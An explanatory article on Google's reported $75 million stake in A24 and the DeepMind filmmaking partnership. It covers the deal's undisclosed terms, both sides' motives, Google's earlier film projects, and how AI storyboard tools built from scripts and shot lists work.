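# Google's $75 million investment in A24 and the DeepMind filmmaking partnership

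## Who are A24 and Google DeepMind?

A24 is an independent film and television company in New York, and Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. On 22 June 2026 they announced a research partnership to develop AI tools for filmmakers. Google also invested in A24 in return for an equity stake, which made it a part-owner. The investment was about $75 million, according to *Google strikes AI partnership with A24* (Kay, 2026).

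The first known project is a tool that generates storyboards. A storyboard is a sequence of images that plans a film's shots before filming. Each panel usually stands for one shot and shows roughly who is in the frame, how close they are, and the camera angle. Directors use storyboards to settle these choices with the crew while changes are still easy to make. Storyboards are a form of previsualization, which includes any rough visual version of a scene made before filming, such as a simple 3D animation.

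### A24

Daniel Katz, David Fenkel and John Hodges founded A24 in August 2012. The company is named after an Italian motorway, where 032c's *The Billion-Dollar Underdog* sets its origin story. A24 began as a distributor, acquiring the rights to other people's films, marketing them and getting them into cinemas. Its first release, *A Glimpse Inside the Mind of Charles Swan III*, came out in February 2013. Harmony Korine's *Spring Breakers* was a success for the company a month later. By the end of that year, A24 had deals with Amazon Prime Video and DirecTV to show its films at home.

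A24 now produces films as well as distributing them. This matters for a partnership about filmmaking tools because a producer is involved while the director is still deciding what to shoot, which is when storyboards are drawn, whereas a distributor typically receives a finished film.

A24's releases won Academy Awards early in the company's history, including best documentary (*Amy*), best visual effects (*Ex Machina*) and best actress (Brie Larson, for *Room*) at the 2016 ceremony. *Moonlight* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once* later won best picture. A 2025 magazine profile of the studio, which *Decoding A24* excerpts, counted 21 Oscars.

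A24's reputation rests on its directors. The company has made a business of backing auteurs, directors whom critics regard as the author of a film and whose taste and preoccupations show in every scene. The film-studies blog Observations on film art, in *A24* (2024), linked the studio with what it called "prestige horror" by directors such as Alex Garland, Robert Eggers and Ari Aster, and credited A24 with doing unusual things that most studios would not try. As part of its attack on the Google deal, Boardroom's *A24 Built Its Brand on Artists; Now It’s Betting on AI* (2026) described the company as a home for auteurs that could also distribute and promote their films on a large scale.

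Unlike most film distributors, A24 is known by name to many of the people who see its films. It sells merchandise and a monthly membership, and some fans consider the company an auteur in its own right, according to the profile in *Decoding A24*. The profile describes a man walking his dog on an A24-branded leash in Manhattan's West Village. 032c asked what it means for a film studio to become "a personality trait".

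The company has also grown. In 2024 the venture capital firm Thrive invested around $75 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, TheWrap reported. A24 now has a music label and a share in an Off Broadway theatre, and its film budgets are much larger. The brothers Josh and Benny Safdie made their name with *Good Time*, an A24 film that cost $2 million. In 2025 each released his own film with the studio, *Marty Supreme* and *The Smashing Machine*, which cost about $70 million apiece. With budgets that size, A24 needs far larger audiences than it did when it released *Good Time*.

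### *Backrooms*, A24's biggest hit

A24 drew its largest audience ever with a much cheaper film, *Backrooms*, a horror film about a furniture-store owner who finds an endless maze of dull yellow rooms behind a wall of his shop. Its director, Kane Parsons, was 20 when it opened on 29 May 2026. He had built a following with a YouTube series based on the same idea, which came from an internet legend, and had made the videos with Blender, a free 3D graphics program. Although Parsons has called AI harmful to creativity, he planned the film's rooms in detail on a computer, again using Blender. The production designer, Danny Vermette, then adapted those designs into more than 30,000 square feet of physical sets.

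Bahr (2026), in *Low-budget films from YouTubers beat ‘Star Wars’ heavyweight at the box office*, reported that *Backrooms* cost $10 million to produce. Screen Daily (2026) put the cost at under $10 million, shared between A24 and Chernin Entertainment. The film took $81.5 million in the United States and Canada and $118 million worldwide in its first three days. A24's previous best opening in North America was $25.5 million, for *Civil War* in 2024.

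Reports of the film's total differ, mostly because the total kept rising. By 22 June, after four weekends, it stood at $301 million worldwide, according to SlashFilm's *Backrooms Did Something No Other A24 Movie Has Done*. Two days later, *Backrooms* (2026), from the French site 24matins, gave a total of about €277 million and a budget of about €9 million. Both numbers fit the dollar figures at a little over 0.9 euros to the dollar. On 7 July, The Express Tribune's *Backrooms crosses $350M worldwide as A24's biggest hit keeps breaking records* (2026) reported that the film had passed $350 million. It passed $400 million in September, and the latest total, from November, is $400.4 million, split almost evenly between North America and the rest of the world.

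That is about 40 times the production budget. *Marty Supreme*, which held the studio's record before *Backrooms*, grossed $191 million on a $70 million budget, less than three times its cost. These multiples overstate what A24 earned from either film, because cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales, the budgets leave out marketing, and A24 was not the only investor in *Backrooms*. Even so, *Backrooms* did far better than the more expensive *Marty Supreme*.

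Exit polls found that the opening-weekend audience was young, with 86% under 35, around 66% under 25 and 44% under 21. Viewers surveyed by the polling firm CinemaScore gave the film a middling B-, and North American ticket sales fell by 70% in the second weekend, so the strong opening owed more to anticipation than to word of mouth.

People at A24 told Screen Daily that more than half of the audience named A24 and the *Backrooms* universe as their reason for coming. That figure doesn't separate the two attractions, and A24 has an interest in the strength of its own brand. The studio's earlier openings are a better guide. A24's name was on every film it had released since 2013, and none before *Backrooms* had opened above $25.5 million in North America. The brand brings people to unfamiliar films, but most of the difference in May 2026 probably came from the following that Parsons already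 had on YouTube.

*Obsession*, another horror film by a young director from YouTube, Curry Barker, is not an A24 film. Focus Features bought it for $14 million at the 2025 Toronto film festival and released it two weeks before *Backrooms*. News stories often pair the two films, and some coverage of the Google deal credits both to A24. The mistake is understandable because the production company Blumhouse-Atomic Monster was involved in both films and they shared the top of the box-office chart. *Obsession* became the bigger hit, grossing $524.6 million worldwide by early December 2026.

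### Google DeepMind and generative AI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. The laboratory became famous for AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis and a colleague, John Jumper, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

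Filmmakers are more likely to encounter DeepMind through its commercial models. Gemini is a family of general-purpose models that work with text, images, sound and video, and can write a script or answer questions about one. Veo makes short video clips with sound from a written description or a still image.

Both are generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from many examples and then produces new text, images, sound or video. The examples are called training data, and for a model that makes pictures they are typically images with captions. The developers hide or distort part of an example, have the model predict what is missing, measure how far off the prediction is, and adjust the numbers inside the model to make the error smaller. After a great many rounds, the model can produce a picture to fit a description that appeared nowhere in its training data. What it draws well and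 whose style it can imitate still depend heavily on the examples. A studio's finished films would therefore be valuable training data, and artists have an interest in knowing whether their work is included.

The most familiar way to use such a model is prompted generation, in which the user types a description and then accepts the result or tries again. A user can get a wide shot of a yellow corridor within moments, but the model also fills in whatever the description left out, such as the height of the ceiling or where the light falls, and those may be the details that matter to a director.

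Google had never held a stake in a film studio before this deal, TheWrap reported. But it has owned YouTube, where Parsons found his audience, since 2006.

### Scott Belsky and A24 Labs

A24 had its own technology group, A24 Labs, before Google invested. Its head, Scott Belsky, spent most of his career in software for designers and artists. He founded Behance, a website where creative people show their work, according to Penguin Random House's *Scott Belsky*. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, bought Behance in 2012, and Belsky joined Adobe. He left in 2016 to invest at the venture capital firm Benchmark, then returned to Adobe, where he became chief product officer and later chief strategy officer.

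Belsky had already encountered the dispute between artists and AI companies at Adobe. His author page on the company's blog, Adobe's *Scott Belsky*, lists a December 2024 post supporting a federal law to protect artists from people who use AI to impersonate their style for profit, and another post about Adobe's plan to offer other companies' generative models to its customers. Adobe was both selling generative AI and asking for limits on its misuse, which is close to the position Belsky later took at A24.

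Scott Belsky left Adobe in March 2025. Kowatek's *Adobe exec Scott Belsky departs for indie movie studio A24* quotes a post on X in which he said that he was joining A24 as a partner and would be "kicking off a few special projects". Some reports on the Google deal wrongly call him a co-founder of A24, which Katz, Fenkel and Hodges had started more than twelve years before he arrived. The title of founder does fit his role at the technology group, A24 Labs, since an event biography on Luma calls him a partner at A24 and the founder of A24 Labs.

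The special projects became public that autumn, when the *New Yorker* reported on Belsky's plans. According to the summary in The Daily Dot's *A24 needs to check themselves before they wreck themselves*, he was assembling a team of engineers and designers whose work would include building internal marketing tools. The tools would predict how a film might perform with different audiences and help the studio find people likely to want to see it. Ravi Nandan, another A24 executive, hoped AI could help studios reach very small communities of viewers.

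The rest of the plan concerned the films themselves. A writer might argue over a character's psychology with a large language model, a kind of AI that produces text. A director might use AI for "pre-visualizing characters, costumes, and particular scenes" before the shoot. Belsky argued that this would let filmmakers take more creative risks, and Nandan presented it as a safe way for them to try the technology, but many fans were immediately angry.

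Previsualization was among A24's plans months before Google invested, so the storyboard tool looks like a continuation of Belsky's plan rather than an idea that came with the investment. But A24 lacked the means to build the underlying models. A24 Labs has about 20 people, which is enough to design a tool and test it with directors, but very few to train large image or video models from scratch.

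## What did the two companies agree, and what does $75 million buy?

The contract between Google and A24 is not public. Public information about it comes from a short post on Google's blog, a Wall Street Journal report from the same day, and news stories that rely mostly on unnamed sources. The companies have confirmed only a few of the terms and have not confirmed the $75 million figure.

### The announcement

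Google announced the deal on 22 June 2026 in a blog post by Eli Collins, a vice president of product at DeepMind. Collins described a research and development collaboration "spanning multiple projects over time". A24's filmmakers would help shape new technology and give DeepMind feedback, and researchers from both companies would work together. Collins mentioned the investment in one short sentence, without giving the amount.

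The post didn't name a tool the companies would build or a date for finishing one. Collins wrote that the goals, technical outputs and creative milestones "will evolve over time". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and A24 team up on AI filmmaking research* called the announcement vague and noted that there were no products or results yet. Outsiders therefore have no way to judge whether the partnership is on schedule, though research agreements are often loose because nobody knows at the start which ideas will work.

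Later that week, A24 spokesperson Sophia Shin described the deal as "a research partnership" in which the studio was helping to shape new tools, according to TheWrap's *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash*. Her statement included no commercial terms.

Even the storyboard tool is missing from Google's post. The Journal made it public, and Cabili (2026) summarised the Journal's report for the business site Quartz in *Google is investing $75 million in A24*. Cabili described the tool as an early project at A24 Labs, so it isn't clear how much of it DeepMind is building. She also wrote that the two companies had been talking since before Scott Belsky joined A24. He left Adobe in March 2025, so the talks lasted more than a year and began long before *Backrooms* opened.

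### The working terms

The agreement is multiyear and non-exclusive, according to both Cabili's summary of the Journal report and TheWrap. Neither gave an end date. Each company can make similar arrangements with others. The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* pointed out that A24 doesn't have to use only Google's tools. A24 Labs could test a rival's video model alongside Veo, or sign a second research deal with another AI company. Google can also develop filmmaking tools with A24's competitors.

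It is less clear whether Google could offer those competitors the tools it develops with A24. That depends on who owns the tools, and a non-exclusive agreement can give ownership to either company.

A24 gets access to DeepMind's research and infrastructure, and DeepMind's researchers will help it develop new workflows. Den of Geek's *Google and A24’s AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well* quotes these terms from Variety. A workflow is the series of steps and tools used to complete a job, such as turning a page of script into storyboard panels. An AI laboratory's infrastructure is mainly the very large collections of computers on which it trains and runs its models. A24 Labs has nothing comparable, so this access could be worth a great deal to it. The value is impossible to estimate because neither company has disclosed how much computing A24 can use, whether A24 pays for that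 computing, or whether it can try models that Google has not released.

Only TheWrap reported that A24 would have access to DeepMind's "data", which could mean anything from research results to training examples. Without a second source, Variety's wording is safer to rely on.

An unnamed source told Reuters of a third benefit, that the studio would get access to DeepMind's "research, infrastructure and global reach" (Rooprai and Chmielewski, 2026, *Google DeepMind signs AI research deal with film studio A24*). Kay attributed the same list, in the same order, to his own sources. The reporters probably heard it from the same person or from people with the same briefing notes, so their stories are weaker confirmation than two independent reports would be.

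Nobody has explained what "global reach" means. It may refer to distribution, which Cabili, Kay and TheWrap all included in the partnership's scope, though Google's post doesn't mention it. Distribution tools would fit A24's earlier plans for software that predicts how a film will do with different audiences. Some of the work may concern how A24 sells its films, although the public argument has been mostly about how they are made.

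The same reports include assurances that Google gets no access to A24's content library and that filmmakers keep creative control. Nobody is telling filmmakers to use the tools, according to mxdwn Movies' *A24 Gives Explanation For Research Partnership With Google's AI Unit* (2026).

### The money

The Journal got the $75 million figure from people familiar with the deal. DeepMind did not comment on the amount when Reuters asked, and A24 did not comment on the deal at all, according to Kay. TheWrap also reported "approximately $75 million", apparently from its own source. The figure is probably about right, since no outlet has reported a different one and neither company has disputed it.

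TheWrap added that the money was tied to the AI deal and was "not a capital raise". In an ordinary capital raise, or funding round, a company seeks a certain sum, agrees with a lead investor on what the company is worth, and sells new shares at that price, often to several investors. TheWrap most likely meant that A24 was not holding such a round and that Google invested alone as part of the research agreement. A24 still received money, and Google still received an equity stake.

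Even if the size of Google's stake became public, it would be an unreliable guide to A24's value. When investors in a funding round exchange only cash for shares, the price reflects what they think the company is worth. Here, Google is also providing research and computing, and A24 is also providing its filmmakers' time and advice. Google might have accepted fewer shares for its money because it valued the advice, or received more because A24 wanted the computing.

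For A24, $75 million is a large sum, but not enough to transform the company. It is slightly more than the budget of *Marty Supreme* and about 43% of the budget of the studio's most expensive production so far, a $175 million adaptation of the video game *Elden Ring* that Alex Garland is directing. Neither company has said what A24 will spend the money on. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the sum is tiny. The Next Web reported that Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure, such as data centres and equipment, which is more than $75 million every four hours.

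### How much of A24 could Google own?

Many reports compare Google's investment with that of Thrive Capital, which led A24's previous funding round in June 2024. The comparison came from the Journal and concerned the amount invested, which Cabili summarised as comparable to Thrive's contribution. It does not establish that Google bought in at the Thrive round's valuation of $3.5 billion, though mxdwn Movies implied something similar when it wrote that Google's deal "matches the valuation metrics" of A24's earlier rounds. The same $75 million would buy a different share of A24 if the company's valuation had changed in the two years between the deals.

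The arithmetic is simple if Google bought new shares. Its stake is the amount it invested divided by the value of the whole company once the money is in:

stake = $75 million ÷ value of A24 after the investment

Neither company has disclosed the stake or the valuation, so the percentages below are illustrations. At a valuation of $3.5 billion, $75 million would buy about 2.1% of A24 (75 ÷ 3,500).

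| Assumed value of A24 | Where the assumption comes from | Stake for $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | A24's 2022 funding round | 3.0% |
| $3.5 billion | The 2024 round that Thrive led | 2.1% |
| $7 billion | Twice the 2024 value | 1.1% |

The method gives a result consistent with reporting on A24's 2022 round. The company raised $225 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, which implies a 9% stake, and Screen Daily reported at the time that the new investors would together hold less than 10%.

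The bottom row of the table may be closer to the truth than the top one. A24's revenue more than doubled in the two years before the Google deal, according to TechRepublic's *AI Goes Hollywood*. If Google paid the same price for each dollar of revenue as Thrive did, A24 would have been worth at least $7 billion. That assumption is doubtful because A24's film budgets have also grown, and higher revenue doesn't always mean higher profit. The success of *Backrooms* would also have helped A24 ask for more, but the companies had been negotiating for over a year and may have settled the price before the film came out.

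The figures for the Thrive round are second-hand. Deadline (2024) noted that A24 and Thrive gave no dollar amount when they announced it, and the $3.5 billion valuation came from Variety's sources, as quoted in Observations on film art. The Information's *What Thrive Capital's A24 Investment Means for Hollywood and AI* reported that Thrive had put in $75 million of a $250 million round. Project Casting's *A24 Raises a Major New Investment* gave matching figures, valuing A24 at $3.25 billion before the round and $3.5 billion after. However, a news extract on Forge's *A24 Films IPO*, a page for people who want to trade shares in private companies, describes a "$100mn investment".

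Celluloid Junkie's *Latest A24 Investment Round Values the Indie Darling at $3.5 Billion* (2024) put outside investors' share of A24 at 12.5%, which also looks too low for a $250 million round. The 2022 investors already had about 9%. Selling $250 million of new shares at a $3.5 billion valuation would have raised the outsiders' total to about 15%, even after diluting the earlier stakes. A $100 million round would have raised it to just under 12%. Either the round was smaller than The Information reported, or some of the money went to earlier investors who were selling their shares, or the 12.5% is wrong. Google's possible stake depends on A24's total value, though, and the 2024 reports agree on that.

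Google almost certainly owns only a small part of A24. For $75 million to buy even 10%, the company would have to be worth $750 million, less than a third of its 2022 value. According to Celluloid Junkie, A24's founders and employees still held the majority in 2024, and a shareholder with 1% or 2% can't outvote them.

Small shareholders can negotiate for influence. Thrive paid $75 million for about 2% of A24, and Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, joined the board as part of the deal, according to TheWrap's *A24 Raises New Funding Led by Josh Kushner’s Thrive Capital*. Ken Fox, whose firm Stripes led the 2022 round, also got a seat. Both seats became public along with the investments. No one has reported a seat for Google, which suggests that it didn't get one, although neither company has ruled it out.

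### What the companies have not published

Google's stake and A24's valuation are undisclosed, but other undisclosed terms would show more about Google's role at A24. One is whether Google has information rights, which entitle an investor to see a company's accounts and sometimes its budgets and plans. These rights are common in private investments and much less visible than a board seat. They could let Google see A24's finances regularly, even though the content library is off limits.

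Ownership of the tools probably matters most to other filmmakers. If Google owns them, it can add them to its own products and sell them to anyone, including studios that care less than A24 about what directors want. If A24 owns them, it can keep them to itself or license them. The companies could also split the rights, with Google keeping improvements to its models and A24 keeping the software its directors use. The only public hint is Demis Hassabis's statement that working with filmmakers would let DeepMind "build new AI features". A feature is normally part of a larger product, so he may have meant Google's own software, but one word in a press statement is weak evidence.

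The companies have also not said what happens if the partnership ends early. TheWrap reported that the money is "tied to" the AI deal, but that does not establish whether Google would keep its shares, or whether A24 would lose access to DeepMind's computers if Google sold those shares. It is also unclear whether Google has paid the whole sum. Collins wrote that Google "has made" an investment, which suggests it has, but large investors sometimes pay in stages as a project meets milestones, and the companies have not published the milestones for this one.

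Neither company appears to have disclosed any of these terms between July and early December 2026, and they may never have to. A24 is private and does not publish accounts as a listed company would. Alphabet publishes accounts, but $75 million is far too small to need listing separately.

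## What does each side want from the partnership?

Google says it wants advice from filmmakers. In its June announcement, it said the collaboration would bring DeepMind "invaluable feedback and guidance from leading artists". In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership* (2026), Demis Hassabis said the best way to develop tools for artists is "to work directly with them". Commentators suspect that Google also wants its software to become the industry standard and hopes its association with A24 will improve its reputation.

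### Why filmmakers' criticism is useful to Google

An image or video model that closely matches its training examples can still produce a joke that doesn't work or a character who looks different from one shot to the next. People have to watch the output to judge these things, and many users of a public video tool discard a bad clip and try again. A director can explain that the camera moves too early or that a character's hair hides her face, which is specific enough for researchers to act on.

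The clearest example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short about a woman whose noisy neighbours keep her awake. Connie He, who used to work at Pixar, directed it with DeepMind researchers. The crew included 45 artists and researchers, according to San Francisco SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics society.

The researchers first fine-tuned Veo, training the finished model a little further on a small set of the production designer's paintings. The heroine then looked right, but when the team described the action in words, her movement was "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre", according to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*. So the researchers built another way to give instructions. An animator made a rough version of the shot in ordinary animation software, and the model repainted it in the film's style while keeping the movement.

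Each shot then went through several rounds of criticism. To avoid starting again every time, the researchers made tools that changed only part of the picture, and used them to add a tuft of hair where the heroine's silhouette looked wrong. They also used the artists' comments to adjust the model that enlarges finished shots to 4K. Google then put that model into Flow, its filmmaking tool for the public.

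Google wrote this account itself, but it includes failures as well as successes and clearly shows how an artist's complaint led to a released product. The film previewed at Sundance in January 2026 and screened in June at the Tribeca Festival, where No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* singled it out as a success for the hybrid method.

The project also shows that Google can get expert criticism without buying part of a studio. A24 adds directors who are making feature films with large budgets and release dates. He's crew set out to explore the technology, whereas the director of a $70 million film can drop a tool that slows the work down, and Google would probably learn more from that than from another short.

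### *The Wizard of Oz* at Sphere

Google had been working with filmmakers for more than a year before the A24 deal. Its largest project was a new version of *The Wizard of Oz* for Sphere, a Las Vegas venue whose screen curves over and around the audience. Google Cloud's *Google and Sphere Announce Technology Partnership and Reveal New Details* (2025) set out the plan in April 2025. James Dolan, who runs the company that owns the venue, made a rights deal with Warner Bros. and heard pitches from several AI companies before choosing Google, Bousquette (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal.

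The frames of the 1939 *The Wizard of Oz* are small, grainy and nearly square, and they had to fill Sphere's 160,000-square-foot screen. *The AI magic behind Sphere's upcoming 'The Wizard of Oz' experience* (Chaban, 2025) described three techniques. Super resolution added detail to the original frames. Outpainting extended the picture beyond its edges, completing characters the camera had cut off. Performance generation created new movement for characters who belonged in a scene but were out of shot. When the Cowardly Lion first pounces, the original film moves between the Scarecrow and the Tin Man, then cuts to Dorothy behind a tree. The plan for Sphere was to keep them all in view. According to Bousquette, AI touched more than 90% of the film.

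Warner Bros. was involved in every change, according to Buzz Hays of Google Cloud, and the team added no dialogue or music. But unlike A24's directors, Victor Fleming, the film's credited director, could not object to the new performances, because he died in 1949. The models improved a great deal after the team fine-tuned them on archive material such as set plans, photographs and the shooting script. The reported terms of the A24 deal keep its content library off limits, so Google could not do the same with A24's films.

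The show opened on 28 August 2025, and Sphere Entertainment said that ticket sales passed $400 million in mid-June 2026, with more than three million tickets sold. By the company's summer earnings call, the number of tickets sold was nearly 3.6 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Las Vegas Sphere drove Sphere Entertainment’s Q2 revenues up 11% to $314M*. In November, Lind (2026), in *The Biz*, called the show "glitteringly successful". Heavy use of AI didn't keep a mass audience away, but it's impossible to tell from these figures how much the AI contributed, because audiences also paid for a famous film, an enormous screen and physical effects in the auditorium.

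The project offered Google more than feedback. Irfan Essa, a DeepMind scientist, told Chaban that it was the "best opportunity to showcase the magic that we develop using AI". Critics infer a similar motive in the A24 deal. The project also had a possible commercial benefit. MediaPost suggested in September 2025 that Google's models could eventually give ordinary creators techniques that previously required a specialist effects studio.

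### Primordial Soup and *Ancestra*

In May 2025 DeepMind agreed to make three short films with Primordial Soup, a new company founded by the director Darren Aronofsky. An emerging filmmaker would direct each one, mentored by Aronofsky and supported by DeepMind's researchers. According to World Screen's *Darren Aronofsky Pacts with Google DeepMind*, Aronofsky said it was time to explore the new tools and "shape them for the future of storytelling". A24 made nearly the same argument a year later.

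The first short, *Ancestra*, premiered at Tribeca in June 2025. Eliza McNitt wrote and directed it, drawing on the story of her own birth. The eight-minute film mixes live action with footage from Veo. According to *Behind “ANCESTRA”* (Mathewson, 2025), more than 200 people from traditional film production worked on it alongside DeepMind's team. They included a storyboard artist, who helped McNitt plan the live-action scenes.

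McNitt wanted an exact camera path for a shot that travels through a human body to the womb. The team built a model of a body, moved a virtual camera through it, and developed a way for Veo to copy the movement. They also used Veo to insert a generated newborn into live-action footage without changing the rest of the picture. McNitt decided what she wanted from each shot, but DeepMind's staff did much of the work with the models. A director without a research team might find these tools much harder to use.

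McNitt praised Veo as "another lens" on the world. MacAndrew (2026), in *Behind DeepMind & Darren Aronofsky's AI-led short film slate*, was less positive about *On This Day…1776*, a series of short clips about the American Revolution that began on TIME's YouTube channel in January 2026. MacAndrew described the series as part of the same deal and found the clips "visually off-kilter", with voices that didn't quite match the animation. TIME Studios said the voices came from union actors. MacAndrew named only one of the three planned shorts, *Ancestra*, and it is unclear whether the other two have come out.

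### Flow and the money for teaching

Google introduced Flow in May 2025 together with Veo 3, and gave Primordial Soup early access to both (No Film School, *Darren Aronofsky Launched a Generative AI Storytelling Venture*). Google decides what Flow can do, but filmmakers tried it before release and their comments shaped the interface, according to Lane (2026) in *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute*. In January 2026 Google was still running Flow Sessions, a programme that gives a group of filmmakers mentoring and unlimited access while they make short films. Lane gave no figures for how widely professionals use the tool.

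Some of Google's film work can't improve a product. Google and the management company Range Media Partners launched AI on Screen, a programme of short films about AI that are "not made with AI", so Google can't use them to learn how its video models behave. The first, *Sweetwater*, is about preserving a loved one's memory digitally. The programme makes more sense as a way to influence how people think about AI, or to win goodwill among filmmakers.

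Google's funding for AI training may serve a similar purpose. In January 2026 Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, announced $2 million for the Sundance Institute to train more than 100,000 artists in basic AI skills, or at most $20 each. Sundance is a non-profit organisation that supports independent filmmakers, though commentators often group the grant with AI companies' deals at film schools. No Film School's *The AI Arms Race Hits Film School* listed Adobe as a backer at the University of Southern California and Runway at New York University, but linked Google only with Sundance.

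The Ankler's *USC to NYU* argued that such programmes get future filmmakers used to particular companies' tools. Sundance Institute's *About the AI Literacy Initiative* describes the training as "product-agnostic" and says it will help filmmakers decide "whether and how" to live with AI. However, Google's plan included scholarships for its own courses. By July 2026 Sundance had a website with free guides and events and was planning a fellowship for artists who want to experiment with AI.

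No Film School's *What You Need to Know About A24's Partnership with Google DeepMind* interprets the A24 deal as the same strategy. If young directors learn to work with Google's models at A24, they may keep using them throughout their careers, and makers of editing software would then have to support those models. This is a plausible inference. A24's directors are too few to matter much as customers, so they would be valuable to Google mainly if other filmmakers copied them.

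### What A24 wants

A24 gets money and access to research that it could not afford to do itself. It also wants influence, or "a seat at the table", as its spokesperson told TheWrap. In another statement, quoted by No Film School, the studio said it wanted "to dictate what tools get built for artists". Google said more modestly that A24 and its filmmakers "can help shape new technology". Google has not publicly promised to build anything A24 asks for, so A24's influence probably depends on how much Google values its cooperation.

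*Hollywood's AI Anxiety on Full Display as Google's A24 Investment Draws Fire* (Dotan, 2026) reports that, according to sources close to A24, artists rather than executives had pushed the studio to explore AI. People close to the studio have an obvious reason to say so. The claim would be more credible if A24's directors made it under their own names.

A24's Scott Belsky says the deal isn't intended to make films cheaper or faster, according to ScreenHub's *A24 and Google have partnered to develop AI filmmaking tools*. TechRepublic reported that he thinks AI companies alienated artists by selling the technology on cost and speed, and that he prefers uses that "preserve creative control and support risk-taking".

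Risk-taking is hard to separate from cost, because directors can take more risks in planning a film when a failed idea costs little. If a tool lets a director see five versions of a difficult scene in an afternoon, it has made experimenting cheaper and faster, even if the film's budget stays the same. Belsky's position is consistent if A24 spends the savings on more ambitious films. But A24 could also spend less, and nothing the companies have published rules that out. Google is willing to promote speed. In his article on *Ancestra*, Mathewson wrote that Veo produced in minutes what would have been slow work with conventional computer graphics.

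### Is Google borrowing A24's reputation?

Erik Barmack, who writes about AI and entertainment for The Ankler, argues in *A24, Google DeepMind and the Dangerous Business of Selling Cool* that Google is "borrowing A24's cultural credibility" to make its plans for AI seem "cooler, safer and more inevitable". A24's logo alone can interest people in a film, he writes, whereas Google is indispensable but "aggressively uncool". Google's problem, in his view, is its image rather than its models. He thinks the risks of the partnership "fall entirely on one side", A24's.

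Google has never said it wants to benefit from A24's reputation, but its behaviour fits that aim. It already had experienced filmmakers to advise it, and it had supported films that could not help improve its models. Its announcement also praised A24's reputation, calling the company "the industry’s most filmmaker-forward studio". But a company that wanted only good criticism might also have gone to A24, because many admired directors work there. Google probably wanted both the reputation and the criticism. If it hoped to look cooler, the first results were poor, since many fans turned on A24 instead of warming to Google.

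Barmack is mostly right that A24 bears the risk, though "entirely" overstates it. Google would be embarrassed if well-known directors tried its tools and publicly rejected them. But losing the whole investment would barely affect Google's finances, while A24 depends on its reputation to sell unfamiliar films. A24's audience is also young, and about half of American adults under 30 think AI will harm society, according to a Pew survey that TechRepublic cited.

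In *A24's Google deal tests whether a cult brand can ever really scale*, the brand consultant Kriston Rucker compared A24 with other companies that had devoted followings. Rucker argued that Patagonia and Red Bull grew by doing more of what their followers already liked. The streetwear label Supreme had relied on scarcity, but VF Corp, which bought it for $2.1 billion in 2020, pushed it towards volume and later sold it for $1.5 billion. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because VF owned all of Supreme and could change what it sold, whereas Google is probably only a small shareholder in A24.

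Audiences have shown little sign of leaving so far. *Backrooms* has earned about $99 million more since the companies announced the deal, but this is weak evidence because the film was already a hit and its director is a well-known critic of AI. A more serious danger is that directors will take their next projects to a studio that promises to avoid AI. Films take years to make, so A24 could lose several directors before the damage showed in its releases.

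The best case for A24 is that it could get a lot from Google without giving up much control, since the deal is non-exclusive and the tools are optional. If the tools work, a director could discover that a scene fails before the crew builds the set, which matters more now that A24's budgets have grown. Directors of small films could plan shots in ways that usually only expensive productions can afford, and that might attract new talent to the studio. Sphere, another Google partner, has already done very well from the company's technology. If A24 had turned Google down, the work would still have continued, because Google already had other filmmakers to advise it.

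A24's advantage might not last, since Google may be free to offer the same tools to other studios. It would also be hard for fans to notice. They can see Google's work on a giant screen in *The Wizard of Oz*, but they don't see storyboards, and they can't tell from a better-planned film which tool helped. A24's directors would be the first to know whether the deal was worth it.

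## How would an AI storyboard tool work?

A24 Labs has not published a design for its storyboard tool, but researchers have published several similar tools. In most of them, a language model divides a script into shots, an image model draws each shot, and the director corrects the results.

### What A24 has said about its tool

Scott Belsky told the Wall Street Journal that the new tools "won’t look anything like the prompted generation type of AI" that makes people uncomfortable, TechRepublic reported, but he didn't describe the alternative. Attack of the Fanboy quotes a post in which he wrote that the workflows were still to be determined, so A24 Labs may not yet have decided how directors will use the tools.

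TechRepublic's article also mentions finding logistical problems before filming. This may only describe what storyboards are for, but if A24's software finds such problems itself, it does considerably more than draw pictures.

Neither company appears to have released or demonstrated the tool by early December 2026, or named a film that used it. In July, the director Adam Wingard promoted his A24 film *Onslaught* on a panel at San Diego Comic-Con. When someone asked about A24's use of AI storyboards, he replied "next question", according to mxdwn's *Adam Wingard Shuts Down A24’s AI Storyboard Question During ‘Onslaught’ SDCC Panel* (2026). The actors beside him didn't comment either. mxdwn interpreted his refusal as support for human artists, but he may just have wanted to talk about his film.

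### From a script to a shot list

A shot list has one entry for each shot in a scene. Each entry usually gives the action, the people in the frame, and the camera's distance, angle and any movement.

Language models can write a first draft. *Camera Artist* (2026) describes a research system that turns short stories into videos. It uses several agents, which are language models that each have instructions for a different job. One agent expands the story into a full script and divides it into scenes by location. Others divide the scenes into shots and choose the framing, lighting and camera movement. A24's directors already have scripts, so they would need only the later steps.

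DeepMind's 2022 system Dramatron worked in similar stages. It started with a one-sentence summary and wrote characters, then a plot, then dialogue. Fifteen theatre and film professionals wrote scripts with it and discussed the experience with the researchers. Dramatron produced only text, but keeping a long piece of work coherent is also difficult for a storyboard tool.

Ordinary software can sort and compare shots much more easily if the shot list describes them under fixed labels rather than in a paragraph of prose. *DramaDirector* (2026) describes a system for making short dramas in which a language model writes every shot this way. In one sample, the shot scale is "Medium close-up", the camera angle is "Eye-level" and the camera motion is "Static".

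The list can also refer to characters and sets that stay the same throughout the film. *COMIC* (2026) presents a system that generates comedy sketches and stores a description and a portrait of each character. It also creates extra views of each set, as if the camera had turned left, right or all the way round. The shots draw on this collection, so the software doesn't have to create a set from scratch each time the script returns to it.

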